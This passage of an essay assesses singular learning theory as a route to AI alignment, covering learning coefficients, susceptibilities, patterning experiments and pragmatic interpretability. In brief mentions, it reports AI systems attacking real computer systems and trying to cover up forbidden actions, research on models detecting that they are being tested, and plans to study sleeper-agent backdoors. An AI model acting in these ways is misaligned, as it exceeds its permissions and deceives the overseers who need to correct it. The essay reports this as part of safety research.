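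According to the post, λ̂ would reach its limiting value of 64 only with more data than the visible universe could hold. A commenter pointed out that the true limit is much lower than 64, as did Watanabe by email, and the author accepted the correction. If complexity grows as (log n)², a limit four times lower is reached with only the square root of the original amount of data, for example 10²⁰ samples instead of 10⁴⁰, so the claim about the visible universe no longer holds for this network. The author maintains that the basic problem remains. The commenter was inclined to agree, but noted that this depends on how the limit grows with the width of the network. In a two-layer linear network, the limit doesn't grow with width at all.

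Another commenter on the post suggested a paper by Zhongtian Chen and Murfet on how λ̂ depends on patterns in the data. The post's author liked the paper but said it didn't address this issue.

If the objection is right, λ̂ still measures complexity, but the algebraic geometry behind it explains less than Murfet's group has claimed. The post exempts models with around 20 parameters and linear networks on highly symmetric tasks. SLT has its best quantitative support in similar cases, the pentagon-and-hexagon network and the deep linear networks, so that support may not count against the objection.

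### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes extremely wide networks. With suitable initial weights, each weight moves less during training in wider networks. In the limit of infinite width, the network behaves like linear regression on a fixed set of features, and training only changes their coefficients. Mathematicians can analyse the path of gradient descent exactly in this limit, so the NTK doesn't need a separate argument connecting Bayesian learning to gradient descent.

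The study of very wide networks has also helped engineers choose hyperparameters, the settings made before training. One is the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. The best learning rate normally falls as a network gets wider, but with a scheme called μP it stays nearly constant. Engineers can therefore find it on a small network, which takes less compute, and use the same value for a large one. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, show the effect in transformers, though they note that the theory doesn't fully explain how well μP works at practical widths. Strictly speaking, μP is not an application of the NTK, because it lets a network's features change during training.

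Murfet called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) probably the main success of deep learning theory, but he doubted that it describes training beyond the earliest phase. The infinite-width limit requires the weights to be independent random numbers, which they are only at the start of training. Researchers can add corrections for finite width, but Murfet thought the resulting theory was less rigorous and deep than SLT. He also said he was no expert on it. His doubt matters for alignment because the NTK's features are fixed, so it can't explain how a network develops new internal structure.

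One weakness of SLT is its treatment of initial weights. Daniel Filan pointed out to Murfet that their size can determine whether a network keeps its features nearly fixed or learns new ones. The closest thing to the initial weights in SLT is the prior, which contributes only a constant to the free energy. Murfet hadn't considered the problem before, but he speculated that the constant might be large enough to explain the effect at the sample sizes people use.

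### Is the simplest solution the shortest?

Murfet bases his argument that learning need not favour the shortest description on his work on error-prone Turing machines. In *Simple versus Short* (2024), he imagines a machine that can run any program written on its tape but misreads each symbol of the program with some small probability. Because these probabilities can vary smoothly, programs become points in a continuous space, and each has a learning coefficient.

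Suppose the machine misreads one particular symbol with probability h. If a single misreading can change the answer, the probability of a wrong answer is proportional to h and the loss to h², so the symbol adds 1/2 to λ. If the program can recover from one misreading, a wrong answer takes two. Its probability is then proportional to h² and the loss to h⁴, so the symbol adds only 1/4. In general, the symbol adds 1/(2(k + 1)) if the program can recover from k misreadings.

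In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) prove a general version. If d errors are possible and the program gives the right answer despite any C of them, then λ is at most d/(2(C + 1)). For example, a program with 10 possible errors, each of which independently affects the answer, has λ = 5. A longer program with 18 possible errors, which gives the right answer despite any one of them, has λ of at most 18/4 = 4.5. If the two programs have equal loss, the posterior favours the longer one.

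A program can tolerate errors without anyone designing it to. Murfet and Troiani study a small machine that accepts a string if it contains the letter A. Once the machine has found an A, it keeps that answer, so many later errors are harmless. Of the 30 errors they consider, 24 have no effect on their own, at least on the six short inputs tested. If only those 24 can occur, λ is at most 6, half what it would be if each of the 24 affected the answer independently.

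The bound covers only a chosen set of errors. If any error is possible, one in the last step can change the answer and leave no time to correct it. Murfet and Troiani do not claim that error correction lowers λ in that case. Murfet also wrote that nobody knows whether neural network training favours error correction. The argument is therefore a good reason not to equate simple with short, but it does not establish which solutions training favours.

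The two ideas are also less opposed than they seem. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which Murfet co-wrote, extends the minimum description length principle to singular models. Under this principle, the best model is the one that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. The paper proves that for networks the extra length of this description depends on the LLC, because a more degenerate solution can be specified with less precision.

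### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues propose a different kind of theory, which they call "learning mechanics" by analogy with physics. It would start from the training process (the architecture, the data and the rule that updates the weights) and aim to predict averages and other coarse quantities that experiments can check, without trying to describe every weight. They point to networks simple enough to solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, and empirical laws for how loss falls with scale.

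They describe SLT as pursuing the same goal with different tools, and hope the two communities will share methods. They don't discuss the gap between SGD and the posterior in connection with SLT. But they argue that the reasons networks find simple, well-generalising functions will depend on specific properties of deep learning and natural data, and are unlikely to be generic, which is close to Skalse's criticism.

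Learning mechanics is also incomplete. Its two main solvable models are deep linear networks, which can only represent linear functions, and kernel methods such as the NTK, which don't learn new features. Simon and colleagues list finding a general model that avoids both limitations as an open problem. They also leave open whether networks minimise some kind of complexity and, if so, which kind. SLT offers a more definite proposal on this than its rivals, because λ has a precise definition, theorems about its role in Bayesian learning and an estimator that works on real networks. But research on infinite width has the better record so far at predicting what SGD will do in a large network.

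## Has the theory produced anything useful for safety?

In the 2024 online discussion where Murfet likened the case for SLT to the case for Bayesian statistics, a sceptic accepted that SLT describes real networks but doubted that it helps with alignment. The sceptic granted that the group's experiments had confirmed some non-trivial predictions, but argued that ordinary experiments could have answered the same questions. Almost any test for large changes in a network, the sceptic said, would have revealed the stages the group found in a small transformer. The sceptic thought a useful theory would help where researchers can't simply check the answer, and saw no clear route from SLT to such a case.

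Murfet replied that some predictions were less obvious. In mid-2023 he had used the free energy formula to predict stages of training in which the loss stays about the same while the LLC falls. At a million samples, a fall of 10 in the LLC lowers the free energy by about 138, so the posterior would strongly favour such a change even though the loss curve wouldn't show it. The group later found one such stage in its language models and two in transformers trained on linear regression. Murfet acknowledged that other measures, such as the curvature of the loss, might also reveal some of these stages. But one could measure thousands of things, and he thought that without the LLC nobody would know which to trust.

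This answers the charge that the predictions are trivial, but a hidden stage matters for safety only if something important changes during it. Murfet conceded that "the pudding has yet to arrive". He asked whether the sceptic would be moved if SLT led to non-trivial claims about what instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback do to a model, and experiments confirmed them. The sceptic called this a reasonable goal and said that interesting predictions, or a notable improvement in predicting how models behave, would be "a large update", even if they covered only some cases.

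Murfet also hoped fine-tuning could be made less shallow. He suspected that parts of a network become rigid as they mature, and wondered whether networks have an equivalent of Yamanaka factors, proteins that return adult cells to a stem-cell-like state. The group planned to apply the LLC to safety fine-tuning and to "sleeper agents", models that researchers train to behave well until a trigger appears.

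### Measuring how a network responds to its data

The group's later work relies on a quantity called susceptibility, which measures how a component of a model responds, under the posterior, to a small change in the data distribution. For a component C, such as an attention head, and a token y (a word or part of a word) that follows a context x, it is

χ = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L]

Here φ_C is the rise in the model's loss when only the weights in C vary, ℓ_xy is the loss on that token, and L is the average loss. The formula follows from weighting the token slightly more in the data, which would change the loss from L to L + h(ℓ_xy − L) for some small h. Since the posterior is proportional to exp(−nβ × loss), the average of φ_C would change at a rate of −nβ times the covariance. Dividing by nβ gives χ. Researchers can therefore estimate the response without retraining the model, by running the same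 kind of random drift as for the LLC and recording which losses rise and fall together.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and the data contains two equally common tokens, with losses 2w² and 0. The average loss is w². Counting the first token more heavily makes the loss steeper around w = 0, so sampled values of w stay closer to zero and the average rise in loss gets smaller. The first token's susceptibility is therefore negative. The second token's is positive and equally large, because counting it more heavily makes the loss flatter.

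Garrett Baker, Murfet and colleagues introduced this measure for neural networks in 2025 and tried it on a three-million-parameter language model. The model has two layers with eight attention heads each, so every token in context has sixteen susceptibilities. The team put these in a table with a row for each head and a column for each token, then looked for the directions in which the columns vary most. Each direction pairs a pattern in the data with a pattern among the heads.

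Wang and Murfet (2026) explain in *Patterning* that the second of these directions corresponds to the induction circuit, which continues phrases that appeared earlier in the text. If a passage mentions "the cat" and later reaches "the" again, heads in the second layer use information from heads in the first layer to find what followed the first "the" and copy it. Tokens that complete a repeated phrase have strongly negative values in this direction, and most others have positive ones. The direction accounts for only about 2% of the variation, compared with 96% for the first. Researchers already knew about induction circuits, so this result mainly shows that the instrument can detect a real structure.

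In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues, including Murfet, looked for structures that nobody had specified beforehand. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, drawn from 13 kinds of text, in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. They linked each token to others with similar susceptibilities and searched for groups with many links inside and few leading out. They found 510 clusters, and most of those they checked in a random sample had a recognisable theme.

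The clusters reflect what a token does as well as which token it is. An asterisk that means multiplication falls in a different cluster from one that marks italics, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. The team's explanation is that each token follows its context for a mixture of reasons, such as grammar or the rules of a programming language. A token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the model's responses to these patterns, minus an average. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons are therefore close together, if the model has learned to respond to those patterns. The team compares this to spectroscopy, in which chemists infer a molecule's structure from the light it absorbs.

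Of the 510 clusters, 259 matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a related model with 70 million parameters, which is good evidence that the clusters are real. But the patterns are mostly things like prepositions, closing quotation marks and HTML tags, and finding these is far from detecting that a model intends to deceive someone. The small model's clusters also held together in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when the team searched the larger models directly, it found only 241 to 358 clusters, possibly because sampling is harder in larger models.

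### Choosing data to produce a structure

If susceptibilities show how data affects structure, researchers can also work backwards from a desired structure to the data that would produce it. Wang and Murfet call this patterning and express the two directions as

dμ = χ dh and dh = χ⁺ dμ

where dh is a small change in how much each part of the data counts, dμ is the resulting change in the measured structure, and χ is now the whole table of susceptibilities. The pseudoinverse χ⁺ finds the smallest change in the data that should have the desired effect. If the link between a structure and its data is ten times weaker, the data must change ten times as much, and if there is no link, no reweighting will work. Weak links are a problem because the equation is accurate only for small changes.

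Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the three-million-parameter design. They picked out tokens with strongly negative values in the induction direction and changed how much those tokens counted in training, with a smooth transition to normal weight for other tokens. They trained four models at each of four settings:

| Setting | Weight of strong induction tokens | Variation in the second direction (one model each) | Effect on the circuit |
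|---|---|---|---|
| Repressed | 0 | 0.98% | Almost no induction heads form |
| Baseline | 1 | 2.96% | Usually one induction head, sometimes two |
| Induced | 2 | 2.88% | Forms earlier and more strongly |
| Strongly induced | 4 | 2.16% | Forms earlier still, often with three induction heads |

The intervention worked in both directions, but it had side effects. Repressing the circuit also changed the model's responses to numbers and parts of words, and every altered model did worse than the baseline on ordinary text. The result is also not very surprising, because someone who knew what induction heads do could probably have chosen similar tokens by searching for repeated phrases. The sceptic had raised this kind of objection.

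A second experiment is closer to the alignment problem. Wang and Murfet used small transformers that judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. One rule, Nested, checks the order of the brackets. Another, Equal-Count, only checks that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The training data leaves out strings such as `))((`, on which the rules disagree, so both rules get every training example right. Tests on the omitted strings show which rule a model has learned.

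Both rules fit the data equally well, so the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC. Adding examples that raise one rule's LLC should therefore favour the other. Susceptibilities indicated that "almost nested" strings would raise the LLC of Nested. These are correctly nested strings followed by two extra closing brackets, such as `(())))`. Both rules reject them, so it isn't obvious that they would affect which rule a model learns.

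With the original data, 100 newly trained models averaged 31% accuracy on the omitted strings, because most had learned Equal-Count and some had learned Nested. When "almost nested" strings replaced about 18% of the training data, all 100 models learned Equal-Count, and the average fell to 0.4%.

Wang and Murfet also tried to favour Nested by adding strings whose numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two. Average accuracy rose to 49.7%, as they had hoped. They had expected this because the new strings would raise the LLC of Equal-Count, but the LLC fell for both rules, and fell more for Nested. They suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for the equation to apply.

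So the susceptibilities predicted the change in the LLCs correctly in one case and wrongly in the other. But in both cases, SGD shifted towards the rule whose LLC had fallen relative to the other's. This is some of the most direct evidence that the LLC can help predict which solution SGD finds, although it comes from a single toy task. It also partly meets the sceptic's broader request for better predictions of behaviour. It doesn't meet the test Murfet proposed, because the experiment trained models from scratch rather than fine-tuning them.

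The method is attractive for alignment because it changed how models behave on the omitted strings without training on any of them. Developers may not know which examples an aligned and a misaligned model would disagree on, or how to label them, and so may be unable to train on those examples directly. Patterning might help in that case. In this experiment, though, Wang and Murfet chose the new strings by comparing models that had learned Nested with models that had learned Equal-Count, and they used tests on the omitted strings to tell which was which. Developers of an advanced AI system might have no aligned model to measure and no reliable test to identify one.

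The measurements also require a lot of computation. Those for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the computation needed to measure a fixed set of tokens grows in proportion to model size, while the computation needed for training grows with its square. However, the induction experiment needed a measurement for every token it reweighted, and larger models train on more tokens. Wang and Murfet suggest reducing the computation by training a second model to predict the susceptibilities, or by intervening only at critical points in training.

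### A test where the structure is known

Interpretability methods are hard to check on neural networks because nobody has a complete account of what a network is doing. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, September 2026), which Murfet co-wrote, avoids this problem by studying simple machines whose workings are fully visible. It uses the same kind of error-prone machine as Murfet's work on error correction.

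Each machine reads a string made of As and Bs, or of 0s and 1s, and must accept it if it contains an A or a 0. The machine has a starting state, two intermediate states, and final states for accepting and rejecting. About 30.5 billion such machines are possible, and 19 million of them give the right answer on all 28 test strings. Many of these differ only in instructions that they never use on the test strings. Ignoring those differences leaves 38,019 machines. For each one, the team estimated a table of susceptibilities, with a row for every test string and a column for every instruction.

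The first theorem concerns machines in which accepted and rejected strings never pass through the same intermediate state. Suppose that rejected strings never visit intermediate state 1. Changing the instructions for that state can't affect the machine's answers to those strings, so its loss on them stays at zero. The susceptibility for a rejected string x and an instruction C for state 1 then simplifies to

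a_C + b_C r_x

where a_C and b_C depend only on the instruction and r_x depends only on the string. Every column in this block of the table is therefore a combination of the same two columns, one made up of ones and the other of the values r_x. In mathematical terms, the block has rank at most 2. The same holds for accepted strings and the states that only rejected strings visit.

All the machines that keep the two kinds of string apart satisfied this bound. That alone is weak evidence for the method, because the algebra guarantees the bound even for estimates made from a few samples. It is more informative that every machine that mixes them exceeded the bound, however the team divided up the states, because the team had not proved that this would happen. The estimated susceptibilities therefore correctly classified every machine as keeping the strings apart or mixing them.

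The second theorem concerns symmetry. Swapping A with 0 and B with 1 leaves the task and some machines unchanged. Under the theorem, swapping the corresponding rows and columns of such a machine's table doesn't change the table either. Sampling noise makes the match imperfect, so the team measured the mismatch on a scale from 0 to 1. With a simulator that meets the theorem's conditions, the median mismatch was 0.015 for machines with the symmetry and 0.183 for the rest. The pattern also appeared with a simulator that doesn't meet those conditions.

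These results are strong evidence that the loss near a solution contains information about how the solution works. They don't show that researchers could recover an unfamiliar algorithm from a large network. The team knew which properties to look for, and it listed the machines instead of training them, so the experiment provides no evidence about SGD.

### A computer-checked foundation

Resolution is also trying to speed up the mathematics. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reports that in October it published a computer-checked proof of Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, on which much of SLT depends. A researcher worked with AI agents on two plans, a readable outline and a 112-page version that broke the proof into small steps. One agent then directed others that worked out the mathematics and wrote it in the proof-checking language Lean. The work took about a week,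 cost an estimated $135,000 in AI use, and produced around 600,000 lines.

The theorem is not new, so the benefit lies in what others can build on it. AI agents can now extend SLT from this foundation, and Lean will reject any step that doesn't follow. Resolution says it has already used the library to extend parts of the theory. It hopes to understand sampling better, which would help with patterning. If progress depends on proving more theorems, this work could speed it up. But Lean can't check whether a theorem's assumptions hold for a real network, and critics of SLT mostly doubt those assumptions.

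### The case for nearer-term work

This work is still far from aligning a frontier model. Wang and Murfet describe the uses of patterning in alignment as prospective, and write that the connection between the structures they measure and safety needs further study. Someone would also have to specify which structures are desirable. One of Wang and Murfet's examples is a model in which no component responds to patterns of deception in the data. That might make the model more honest, but a model also needs to recognise deception to warn a user about a scam.

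Two leading interpretability teams have moved towards work with more immediate uses. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why they moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. They now measure their progress on concrete test tasks. They think curiosity-driven research can be very effective but can also disappear down "rabbit holes", so they recommend limiting the time spent on exploration. They also recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and designing something more complex only if these fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gives the example of work at Anthropic on whether a Claude model detected that it was being tested, where simply adjusting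 the model's internal activity worked better than more complicated methods.

Lindsey (2026) describes a similar move by Anthropic's team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading what they write. Another is that AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

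These arguments about interpretability in general are also relevant to SLT. If dangerous systems could arrive within a few years, a method that works on three-million-parameter models may not be ready in time. Given DeepMind's preference for simple methods, patterning would also have to outperform ordinary data selection on an important task.

The strongest reply is that a theory of learning might show what a training run will produce before it finishes, whereas looking inside a model can reveal a problem once the model exists. Another participant in the 2024 discussion argued that few other approaches could support strong claims about a model before training is complete. Such claims would be valuable if a model could be dangerous during testing or even during training. This is a good reason for some people to work on SLT while most safety teams concentrate on current models, but so far the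 theory has supported such claims only for very small systems.
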